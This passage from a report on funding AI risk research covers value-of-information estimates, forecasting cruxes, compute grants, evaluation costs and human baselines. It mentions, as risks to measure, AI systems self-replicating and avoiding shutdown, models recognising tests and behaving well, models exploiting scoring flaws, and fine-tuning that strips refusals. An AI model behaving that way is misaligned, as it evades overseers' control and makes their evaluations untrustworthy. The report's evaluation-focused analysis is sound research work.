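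Few funders use such estimates to choose studies. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, found that most set priorities by consensus among experts and other interested parties. *Approaches to prioritising research for clinical trial networks* reviewed 78 studies of how networks and funders rank proposed trials. They ranked trials by discussion and judgement in 57 of the studies, and by quantitative methods such as value of information in only 6. *Quantitative benefit–harm assessment for setting research priorities* reports growing interest in such methods among some large agencies, including the US National Institutes of Health, but these agencies may not follow the resulting rankings.

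A pilot at SWOG, a US network that runs cancer trials, tested whether reviewers would follow estimates of a trial's value. *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* (Carlson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) estimated the value of nine proposed trials. Members of SWOG's executive committee scored each proposal from 1 (best) to 5, then scored it again after seeing the estimate. The scores changed for eight of the nine, but no proposal moved between approval and rejection. The proposal with by far the highest estimated value, $16.4 billion, was a trial for cancers whose original site is unknown. It scored 4.00 both times, which tied for the worst final score.

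In a survey afterwards, five of the 12 committee members who replied supported adding the estimates to the review process and two opposed it. The pilot covered only one committee and nine proposals, so it can't show how funders behave in general. The committee may have had good reasons to depart from the ranking, since its members cared about feasibility and scientific strength as well as expected returns.

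Some estimates in the pilot were negative, the lowest at −$2.1 billion. The standard formula cannot produce a negative value, because a decision-maker can always ignore a result. But Carlson and colleagues counted the cost of treatment, and many trials tested very expensive drugs. A successful trial could lead doctors to prescribe a drug that costs more than its benefits are worth. Information can therefore do net harm when the people who act on it have different aims from the person who paid for it. This problem is more serious for research on dangerous technology.

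### Which questions would change forecasts of AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, has made the best-known attempts to apply similar ideas to AI. In two studies published in 2024, both funded by Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), it looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100.

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about an AI catastrophe and 11 sceptics for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Catastrophe here meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other specialists, while nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

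Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. They and the researchers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, and 33 of these became forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on most of these questions, estimating how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened.

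The groups hardly converged. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of the concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave a different reason, that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The reduction is small partly because the sceptics' initial estimates were so low. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that they will later raise it to 1%. Several popular subjects of debate, such as whether AI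 will speed up economic growth by 2030, mattered even less to either group.

Rosenberg and colleagues also call their measure "value of information", but it measures changes in belief. For a crux C and an outcome U, it amounts to the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove:

1 − [P(C) × H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U|not C))] / H(P(U))

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), a standard measure of uncertainty that is highest at p = 50%. In their example, a forecaster named Alice puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show the ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her estimate would rise to 28% if it does and fall to 15.7% if it does not. The answer would remove about 2% of her uncertainty, roughly as much as the stronger cruxes for the concerned group.

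The answer might still be worth nothing for a decision. If Alice faced the choice in the worked example, where the safeguard pays for itself above 10%, she would buy it at either 28% or 15.7%. The report also describes a forecaster at 25% who has a one-in-five chance of dropping to 6.2% and would otherwise rise to 29.7%. This forecaster would not buy the safeguard at 6.2%, so the answer would be worth 0.2 × (10 − 6.2) = 0.76.

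*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tried a more systematic way of finding cruxes. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each, asking which events before 2100 would most change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. A team turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for settling them. Eight forecasters then judged how much the answer to each question would change their minds. The researchers compared 13 of these questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting sites.

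Nine of the 13 new questions scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). However, the popular questions were a weak comparison because nobody had written them to predict extinction. The forecasters were also few and fairly sceptical, and they made many of their estimates in under a minute.

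The larger difficulty for a funder is that no grant can answer the top-ranked question early. That question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and society would respond ineffectually, removed 6.3% of the forecasters' uncertainty on average. The METR crux in *Roots of Disagreement* is more useful to a funder because evaluators can already test for the abilities it covers. Questions about advanced abilities and alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, appealed more to the experts than to the superforecasters, so the same measurement could be valuable to one group of decision-makers and nearly useless to another.

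Follow-up has been limited, partly because the earliest questions will not be settled until 2030. *Metaculus' Conditional Trees (2024)* opened ten of them to public forecasting. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, reported that specialists and superforecasters in an earlier tournament had also failed to persuade each other in four months of discussion. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, addressed both the biological risk from language models and how well safeguards would work. Their study is closer to a value-of-information calculation because it links a forecast to an action a government or company could take.

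### Objections

The case for calculating the value of AI risk data depends on four disputable premises: that someone can put probabilities on the harm, that a known decision-maker will use the result, that the result will not help anyone do harm, and that it will stay relevant long enough to matter.

**The probabilities are guesses.** Experience does little to correct forecasts of rare catastrophes. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the field as having slow feedback on accuracy and few reliable proxies for long-run outcomes. Estimates can also depend on how a question is worded. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's (2025)*, a critic's post, notes that a change in wording altered people's estimates in one of the institute's own surveys on existential risk.

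A funder can respond by repeating the calculation with different probabilities. For the single test in the worked example, the results are:

| Chance of harm before the test | Best choice without data | EVPI | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No safeguard | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5% | No safeguard | 4.5 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Either | 9 | 6.3 |
| 20% | Safeguard | 8 | 3.6 |
| 50% | Safeguard | 5 | 0 |

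If the test costs 1 unit, it is worth buying at 5%, 10% and 20%, so a funder doesn't need to know which estimate is right. The test is worth most to a funder who is unsure whether to act, and nothing to one who is already confident either way. A funder who gave equal weight to the final medians in *Roots of Disagreement*, 0.12% and 20%, would estimate about 10%. Expert disagreement can therefore be a reason to buy data, even if it makes any single estimate hard to trust.

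The test's quality is also a guess, and this part of the objection is harder to answer. Suppose some dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, which cuts its sensitivity from 80% to 50%. At a 5% chance of harm, the test's value would fall from 2.65 to 1.3. Rothery and colleagues advise analysts to include doubts about their own model where they can, because leaving them out amounts to assuming the model is perfect.

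A funder of AI safety research often can't say who would act on a result, or how, whereas a health service knows which treatment it has to approve. If-then commitments partly solve this by specifying the decision in advance, and Coefficient Giving notes that 16 AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. But a company can revise its commitments or interpret an unclear result in its own favour.

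A funder can account for the chance that no one acts on the data by multiplying its value by the probability that someone will. Suppose the chance of harm is 5%, and a test costs 1 unit and would be worth 2.65 units to a developer who uses it. The test is a good purchase only if the chance of action is above about 38%. Published data can also inform several decisions at once, and a calculation for one developer would miss the value to others. But a funder who cannot name one plausible user has little reason to expect several.

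**Some results help attackers.** A published evaluation may show criminals which model is best at breaking into computers, or which safeguards fail. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) points out that the skills a model needs to find and fix weaknesses in software can also help an attacker exploit them. The AI company proposes that researchers measure how much a change to a model helps defenders and attackers each, instead of the model's raw ability.

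Funders can likewise count the harm from publishing research results against the benefit. In the worked example, the test loses all its value if publishing the result adds 2.65 percentage points to the chance of a harm that the safeguard would not prevent. For many evaluations the added risk is probably much smaller, because an attacker with access to the model could run a similar test. The objection is stronger for detailed methods in biology or cybersecurity. In those cases, a funder can often keep most of the benefit by publishing the overall score and giving the details only to people who can fix the problem.

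**Measurements go out of date, sometimes quickly.** According to Coefficient Giving, the best models scored less than 2% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, when it came out, and OpenAI later reported 25% for o3. Epoch AI then added Tier 4, a set of 50 still harder problems, on which the best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

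The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems, described in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The errors explain little of the rise. Even if they had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to answer correctly, excluding those problems would raise the early score only from 5% to about 9%.

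Tier 4 therefore distinguished between the best systems for about fourteen months. The penicillin, kidney and cancer studies all assumed that their results would inform decisions for ten years. If a result is equally useful each year, fourteen months of use is worth about 12% of ten years of use. METR's shortage of long tasks is a similar problem.

Some results stay useful longer than others. If a test shows that a model can do something dangerous, later and stronger models can probably do it too, so the finding remains useful after the benchmark is saturated. A finding that a model cannot do it may be out of date by the next release. Measurements of how long people take to complete a task don't depend on the model, so evaluators can keep using them until the task becomes too easy for models.

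The value of data also depends on how soon they arrive. The larger penicillin trial would have taken 46 months to finish, more than three times as long as Tier 4 remained useful. If a funder expects a company or government to decide on a safeguard within a year, a rough answer in three months may be more useful than a precise one in eighteen.

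## Grants of computing power

A compute grant gives researchers computing time, cloud credits or paid access to a model instead of cash. Funders can award one quickly, which suits a field whose results go out of date within months. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme that gives US researchers free computing, decides on small requests within two weeks, according to *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025). But recipients can use the grant only for computing, so it helps only if the study is short of computing.

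### What each kind of grant buys

The form of a grant determines which models a researcher can test and what the researcher can do to them. People can use closed models only through the developer's servers, while anyone can download and alter an open-weight model.

| Grant | What it pays for | Studies it allows | Studies it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model credits | Queries to a company's model over the internet | Benchmarks and agent tests on the newest commercial models | Studies of a closed model's internal workings |
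| Cloud credits | Rented GPUs, the processors that run AI models | Running, altering and inspecting open-weight models | The same work on closed models |
| Cluster time | A share of a machine that many teams use | Long series of training experiments on open-weight models | Work on closed models, or work that cannot wait in a queue |
| Fine-tuning credits | Further training of models that a service hosts | Tests of whether extra training removes safeguards | Work on models that the service does not host |

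Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, and it can reveal things that ordinary queries cannot. When a model fails a test of hazardous knowledge, it may lack the knowledge or have learned to withhold it. A researcher can train the model to stop refusing and then repeat the test. If the model passes after only a little training, it already had the knowledge.

Thinking Machines Lab, which runs the fine-tuning service Tinker, suggests using Tinker credits for tests like this. It also suggests testing filters that remove hazardous documents from training data, by measuring what a model can still learn from the documents that pass. Outsiders can rarely do such work on the newest closed models, and they need the developer's agreement to test a version without safeguards.

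### What an evaluation costs

Some evaluations are cheap enough to run without a grant. *CFAgentBench* (2026) has 40 tasks in construction finance, and running each five times would cost $12 to $57 in total, depending on the Claude model. *ResearchGym* (2026), in which agents attempt AI research, costs more, at over $300 for model credits and about $360 for GPU time.

Costs rise with the number of steps an agent takes, because each step requires at least one more query to the model. *EarlyEval* (2026), a paper on predicting an agent's result before it finishes, gives a cost of more than $2,200 for one run of a software benchmark with the most expensive of three models. A team that is still adjusting its test may need dozens of runs.

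Failed runs can account for most of the cost of testing AI models. *AutoformBench* (2026) tested nine models on 341 tasks in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The tests cost $125,606, and 61.8% of that went on unsuccessful runs. Just over half of the total went on 125 tasks that at most one model could solve. A funder could save money by leaving those tasks out, but they are the ones that will show whether the next models have improved.

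Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives enough detail to work out a full budget for its mathematics test. The test consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt.

| Plan | Calculation | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one attempt per problem | 68 × $300 | $20,400 |
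| One model, three attempts per problem | 3 × $20,400 | $61,200 |
| Five models, one attempt per problem | 5 × $20,400 | $102,000 |
| Five models, three attempts per problem | 15 × $20,400 | $306,000 |

Epoch AI tested five models once each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the others solved none. *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom's full account of the test, reports that Astra's total rose to five after further attempts, many with larger budgets. All the attempts with Astra cost more than $220,000, about eleven times the planned cost of testing it once.

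The extra attempts show that a small budget can miss abilities a model has. For three of the five problems, every solution cost more than $300, and the most expensive cost $1,384. On two of the problems, Astra succeeded in only one of three attempts. If a model has a one-in-three chance of succeeding at a task, a single attempt will miss the ability 67% of the time, three attempts 30% and five attempts 13%. An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability therefore needs money for repeated attempts, and a grant that covers only one may give false reassurance.

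A budget also needs room for overruns. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices when Epoch AI ran the test, so the software calculated spending using an older model's prices. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 used $545 to $572. On those figures, the main run used roughly $37,000 of computing at list prices, although Adamczewski and Bloom report a cost of roughly $20,000. They disregarded one solution that had gone over the limit.

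Testing the best models is also getting more expensive. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of running three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. Each year, the cost of testing the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18, while the cost of reaching any given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10. The newest models cost more to test because they produce much more text while working out an answer, which outweighs the falling price of each word.

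At those rates, a $20,400 test would cost between about $61,000 and $367,000 to run on next year's best model, and between about $2,000 and $4,000 to run on a model that matches this year's score. The upper figure is doubtful because the trend for the best models rests on only five to seven models per benchmark, and the average cost of SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, stayed roughly flat. Evaluators can also cap their spending, as Epoch AI did. A fixed sum may still buy fewer runs each year, so a funder who wants to keep testing new models could define a grant as a number of full test runs on the best model available.

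A spending cap keeps a test affordable, but the score shows only what a model can do within that cap. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. It is unclear how much of the difference came from a better model and how much from more spending.

### Programmes in late 2026

NAIRR is the broadest of the current programmes. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads it, says it has supported more than 800 research projects since it began as a pilot in January 2024. NAIRR offers time on government-funded supercomputers, and companies contribute cloud computing and model credits. Anthropic and OpenAI were listed as contributors in September 2025.

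Applicants for a full award write up to three pages. At least two reviewers assess the research plan, the team's readiness and the amount of computing requested, and a committee then matches successful projects to machines. Awards come within three months and last up to a year, and recipients must share their results openly. Michael and Middelkoop advise applicants to show their calculations. They label as excellent one request for $16,000 of credits to run a public data service for a year, although the prices listed in it add up to $16,500.

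NAIRR has never set aside a fixed share of its computing power for AI safety, and it has given the subject less priority over time. The NAIRR Pilot instructions for the first call emphasised "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", including testing and evaluation. *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (Antypas, 2024) reported more than 150 submissions by the deadline in March 2024. By May, safety was one of five subject areas listed in the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024), alongside cancer treatment and agriculture. By September 2025, one of six focus areas covered interpretability, security and trust together with methods for scientific discovery.

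New public money in the US is going mainly to AI for science. NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run NAIRR. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) links the centre to the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The money pays for coordination, not for research or hardware, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NSF has also announced $100 million for regional computing hubs, also for science. Senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to give NAIRR a permanent legal basis, but FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* noted that Congress had yet to pass it.

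The UK's AI Research Resource includes two public machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, and researchers compete for time on them, free of charge. When the government expanded the programme in November 2023, it promised priority access to its own AI safety institute, now the AI Security Institute. Priority access reserves capacity for the institute, which can then choose which risks to study.

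The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, runs a cluster of 256 GPUs solely for research on machine learning safety. The center's *Compute Cluster* describes access as free. Large jobs get lower priority in the queue, and the center's *New Project Approval Form* warns that GPUs may be impossible to reserve before conference deadlines.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits and up to six months of support. Applicants submit a one-page summary, which the lab promises to review within a week of the deadline. Reviewers of evaluation proposals consider whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, a useful criterion because existing benchmarks have faults. Suggested topics include hazardous training data, safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and models that exploit flaws in how developers score them.

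The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, offers computing power along with cash and office space in San Francisco and Berlin. Grants usually range from $30,000 to $100,000, according to its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*. The institute prefers applicants who will work at one of its hubs and favors projects that rely mostly on AI to do the work. Its topics include AI insurance and independent assessment of AI risk, but also nanotechnology and brain emulation.

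| Programme | Who can apply | Capacity reserved for AI risk | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Researchers and educators at US organisations | None | Open, and moving from a pilot to a permanent service |
| UK AI Research Resource | UK researchers | Priority access for the AI Security Institute | In service |
| Center for AI Safety cluster | Mainly professors | All of it, for machine-learning safety in general | Closed to new applicants in April 2025, with no reopening announced |
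| Thinking Machines grants | Anyone with a relevant safety project | All of it, with suggested topics | Applications closed on 25 September |
| Foresight hubs | Individuals, teams and organisations | Some topics, without fixed shares | Applications closed on 31 October, with decisions due around the end of January |

None of the five programs guarantees computing power for a particular risk, such as unsafe answers in African languages or failures that spread between agents. A team studying one of these risks has to compete with every other safety project and, at NAIRR, with every other kind of AI research.

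### How other sciences share scarce machines

Astronomers have long rationed time on the Hubble Space Telescope, because requests exceed the available time several times over. The Space Telescope Science Institute, which runs Hubble's science programme, allocates most of the time based on rankings by panels of astronomers. Since 2018 it has hidden applicants' names from the panels until they have judged the science. The panels then check that each team has the expertise to do the work.

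Before the change, proposals led by men usually had a higher success rate than those led by women. In the first round with names hidden, 8.7% of proposals led by women succeeded, compared with 8.0% of those led by men. This single round, with a few dozen winners, is weak evidence that names had influenced the earlier rankings.

The institute's director can award up to about a tenth of Hubble's time without the usual competition. In December 1995 Robert Williams, then the director, used ten days to photograph a small, apparently empty patch of sky, although some prominent astronomers expected it to show little. The image, called the Hubble Deep Field, revealed about 3,000 galaxies, and the institute released the data within weeks. It is the most famous example in favor of discretionary time, but it was chosen because it succeeded, and discretionary projects that found nothing are easy to forget.

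Hubble also gives large blocks of time to surveys whose data many researchers will use. These surveys must release their data at once, while ordinary observers usually have exclusive use of theirs for several months. CANDELS, a survey of distant galaxies approved in 2010, received 902 orbits of observing time on those terms.

The US Department of Energy awards most of the time on its largest supercomputers through two competitions. INCITE, which is open to researchers from any country and almost any field, receives about 60%. Its reviewers judge the science and, separately, whether the team's software is ready for such a large machine. The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) receives roughly 20 to 30% and favours projects that serve the department's missions, including responses to national emergencies. The directors of the computing centres give out the rest, often to teams preparing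 a larger request.

Smaller awards need less review. NSF's ACCESS programme, which allocates time on university supercomputers, approves its smallest requests within days based on a one-page abstract, but considers the largest only twice a year, according to Granted's *AI Compute Grants in 2026*. NERSC, another Department of Energy centre, invites proposals on a specific subject. Its 2026 call offered up to 10,000 hours on machines with four GPUs each for projects on AI for science (Cummings, 2026, *NERSC Opens AI for Science Call With Free Supercomputer Access*).

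### Rules a compute funder could copy

Safety was only a theme in NAIRR, and it lost ground as the programme's priorities changed. A fixed share of computing time for named risks, like ALCC's share for the department's missions, would be harder to cut. The funder could release unused time to the open competition rather than support weak proposals to fill the quota.

A funder with $2 million of model credits a year could put $1.2 million into an open competition, $500,000 into research on named risks and $300,000 into quick awards. The $500,000 for named risks would pay for 24 passes of a test as expensive as FrontierMath Erdős, enough to test eight models three times each. That would allow a substantial study of one neglected risk, but would cover several only thinly.

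Quick awards let a team test a new model while the result still matters and measure costs before asking for more. NAIRR's start-up awards last up to three months and are meant partly for such trials. A funder could require a small trial before every large award. Such a trial would probably have revealed the pricing problem in Epoch AI's test.

Recipients should also have to publish their failures and costs. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce AI's successes in mathematics without disclosing how many attempts failed. Gundlach and colleagues want evaluators to publish what each test cost. The survey teams that get the most time on the Hubble telescope give up exclusive use of their data, which suggests a fair bargain for computing grants. But AI risk research needs an exception for dangerous details. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science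 & Safety Nodes RFP* requires recipients to release all code, data and outputs, which would be unwise for a study that finds a cheap way to remove a model's safeguards.

Hubble's practice of hiding applicants' names would be harder to copy. It could help newcomers, but reviewers in a small field may recognise a project from its description. A funder also has to know who will receive access to hazardous material, though it could check identities after ranking the proposals, as Hubble's panels do with expertise.

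Computing power is for sale, unlike time on the Hubble telescope, so a funder with cash should usually give cash and let the team decide how much to spend on computing. Compute grants make more sense when a company donates the credits, or when the funder can buy them at a discount or already owns a computer cluster.

### Is computing what evaluators lack?

For some studies, skilled people are clearly scarcer than GPUs, which critics can use as an argument against compute grants. The main cost of the open problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* is paying mathematicians to write the problems and the programs that check answers. Gaikwad's multilingual test had enough computing power but too few native speakers. Uplift studies need volunteers and laboratories, which compute credits cannot pay for.

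For agent tests on the best models, computing can cost as much as the researcher's pay. Anthropic's fellowship for safety researchers provides about $60,000 of computing over four months, according to Granted. Fellows in the UK receive a stipend of £2,310 a week, or about £39,000 over the same period. The Center for AI Safety could not meet demand for its compute cluster. *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* cited limited capacity when the form closed to new applicants.

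Studies differ in how much computing and staff time they need, so a funder should ask for a staffing plan along with the estimate of computing. A team with $50,000 of computing credits will produce nothing if it has nobody to write the tasks. Foresight avoids this problem by offering both cash and computing, as does the Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Dependence on the companies under test

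Evaluators who use donated credits may hesitate to publish results that embarrass the donor. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, for example, gives outside researchers a stipend, model credits and mentoring from OpenAI staff, but no access to internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. Fellows may do excellent work, but a funder who wants an independent check on OpenAI should not rely on them alone.

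Companies can also learn about a test in advance or withdraw their support. NAIRR's matching committee includes a representative of every organisation that provides resources. Applicants can hide their proposals from the companies if they want only government-funded machines, but not if they need a company's model. By September 2025, Amazon, Google and Nvidia had paused their cloud computing contributions to the programme.

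A funder can remove much of researchers' financial dependence on an AI company by buying credits at list price, perhaps through an intermediary that doesn't tell the company which team is using them. A full run costs $20,400, which many foundations can afford. Foresight recommends that researchers own their hardware, which protects them from price rises and loss of access, but they can run only open-weight models on it. Researchers also can't buy early access to models. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's cooperation to test a pre-release version of Astra.

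### Could the grants speed up AI development?

The GPUs a researcher uses to measure a risk could also train a more capable model. The Center for AI Safety allows only projects it has approved in advance on its computing cluster, and can suspend anyone who uses the cluster for something else. These rules are probably enough for small grants, because $50,000 of credits adds almost nothing to what the largest developers already spend on training.

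Recipients' publications may matter more than the computing power they use. Developers often train models on tasks that a program can score, and a good benchmark supplies such tasks. A public test of automated AI research could therefore help a company improve its models at AI research. The funder can reduce this risk by keeping some tasks private while still releasing the scores and costs. It could also favour subjects such as unsafe answers in neglected languages, where training a model to do better on the test would mostly make it safer.

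## Grants for collecting data

A data-collection grant funds people to produce new evidence, mainly in the form of a dataset, a set of tasks or a series of measurements. Researchers can use computing power to run an AI system on a task thousands of times, but those runs don't show how long the task takes a person, whether a novice could follow the system's advice in a laboratory, or how many people have lost money to AI-assisted scams. Most of the money goes to experts' time, payments to volunteers, laboratory space, record-keeping and years of maintenance.

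Even tests that run entirely on computers need some of this work. Testing a new model takes METR at least one to two weeks, although its six runs of each task should in theory all finish in about a day. The process takes longer because software breaks, tasks need fixing, and several people have to check suspicious runs for cases where the model exploited a flaw in the scoring.

### Human baselines

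METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average. For tasks without reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

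Measured human times are scarcest for long tasks. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, the number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, but the number of these with measured human times fell from six to five. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours.

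The interval is wide because METR can only locate a model's horizon with tasks that the model sometimes fails. If a model succeeds on half of the tasks of a certain length, the margin of error on its success rate is about 44 percentage points with five such tasks and about 20 points with 25. On METR's curve, with β at 0.6, the success rate near the 50% point falls by about 15 points each time the task length doubles. Five tasks alone would therefore locate the horizon only to within a factor of about 7.5 in either direction, and 25 tasks to within a factor of about 2.5. The real intervals are narrower than five tasks alone would give, because shorter tasks also provide some information.

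METR's results show the benefit of adding tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate with the old suite to 2.3 times with the new one. The estimate for its successor, Opus 4.6, was twice that of the previous leader, a model released two months earlier. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval was too wide to show whether progress had sped up.

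METR's November 2026 update eases the shortage of long tasks, but perhaps not the shortage of data on how long people actually take to do them. Newsroom America describes the new tasks as "estimated" to take people far longer than the old ones. The update also requires another kind of human baseline. In one task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. To test judgement this way, an evaluator has to pay people both to do the task and to decide what counts as doing it well.

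The table estimates the cost of a modest set of baselines, assuming 20 new tasks of 16 hours each and three successful attempts per task. The $150 hourly rate is the one METR assumed for skilled work in a different study, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The failure rate and the design time are guesses.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 20 tasks × 3 experts × 16 hours × $150 | $144,000 |
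| Failed attempts | One for each success, also lasting 16 hours | $144,000 |
| Writing and checking the tasks | 20 tasks × 60 hours × $150 | $180,000 |
| Total | | $468,000 |

Evaluators can reuse these times for every later model until the tasks become too easy, so the cost per model may be small. But if horizons keep doubling every four months, tasks that match the best models will be eight times as long after a year. The successful attempts alone would then cost about $1.15 million, and each expert would need more than three working weeks per task.

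An evaluator can save money by asking experts to estimate how long every task takes, but measuring the time for only a random sample. If the estimates for the sampled tasks are, say, 30% too low on average, the evaluator can correct the rest accordingly. Without random sampling, this correction could be misleading, because the tasks that are easiest to measure are probably unusual.

Another way is to use records of work people have already done. The Decoder describes how METR did this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR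 then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each per run to improve on a recent record, and two of them improved it by about 1% and 1.5%. This baseline needed no new human attempts, but METR considers it very uncertain. Few dangerous activities have such well-organized public records.

A funder also has to decide whose time to measure. In *Against the METR graph*, published by Transformer, Nathan Witkin objects that METR's results rest on a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR accepts part of the point. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced its method, found that horizons can differ by a large factor depending on the subject and on the people used for comparison. But Witkin goes too far when he concludes that the measure shows almost nothing of substance. A consistent bias in human times would distort thresholds set in hours but not the growth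 rate.

The timing method also introduces biases. Suppose two experts finish a task in 10 and 20 hours and a third gives up after 40. METR's method would leave out the failed attempt and record about 14 hours, although that attempt suggests the task is harder. METR thinks its times are more likely to be too long than too short, because its contractors know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. A grant could pay to time a second group of experts who know the software well, which would show how large this effect is.

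### Uplift studies

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest uplift study in a biology laboratory so far. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran the study in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and each could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

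The tasks used harmless materials to represent the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced each one.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was therefore 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

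Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and the tasks turned out to be much harder than their pilot tests suggested. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The two constants set a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 250 people per group, more than three times as many as this trial had. A funder could reduce the risk of such a shortfall by paying for a larger pilot first.

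Finer measurements also help, because many people who fail to finish still make progress. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 68.8% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. A statistical model that combined all five tasks in the study estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These results suggest a modest benefit, but they are weaker than they look because the steps are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, and because the researchers chose the combined analysis only after seeing how few people finished.

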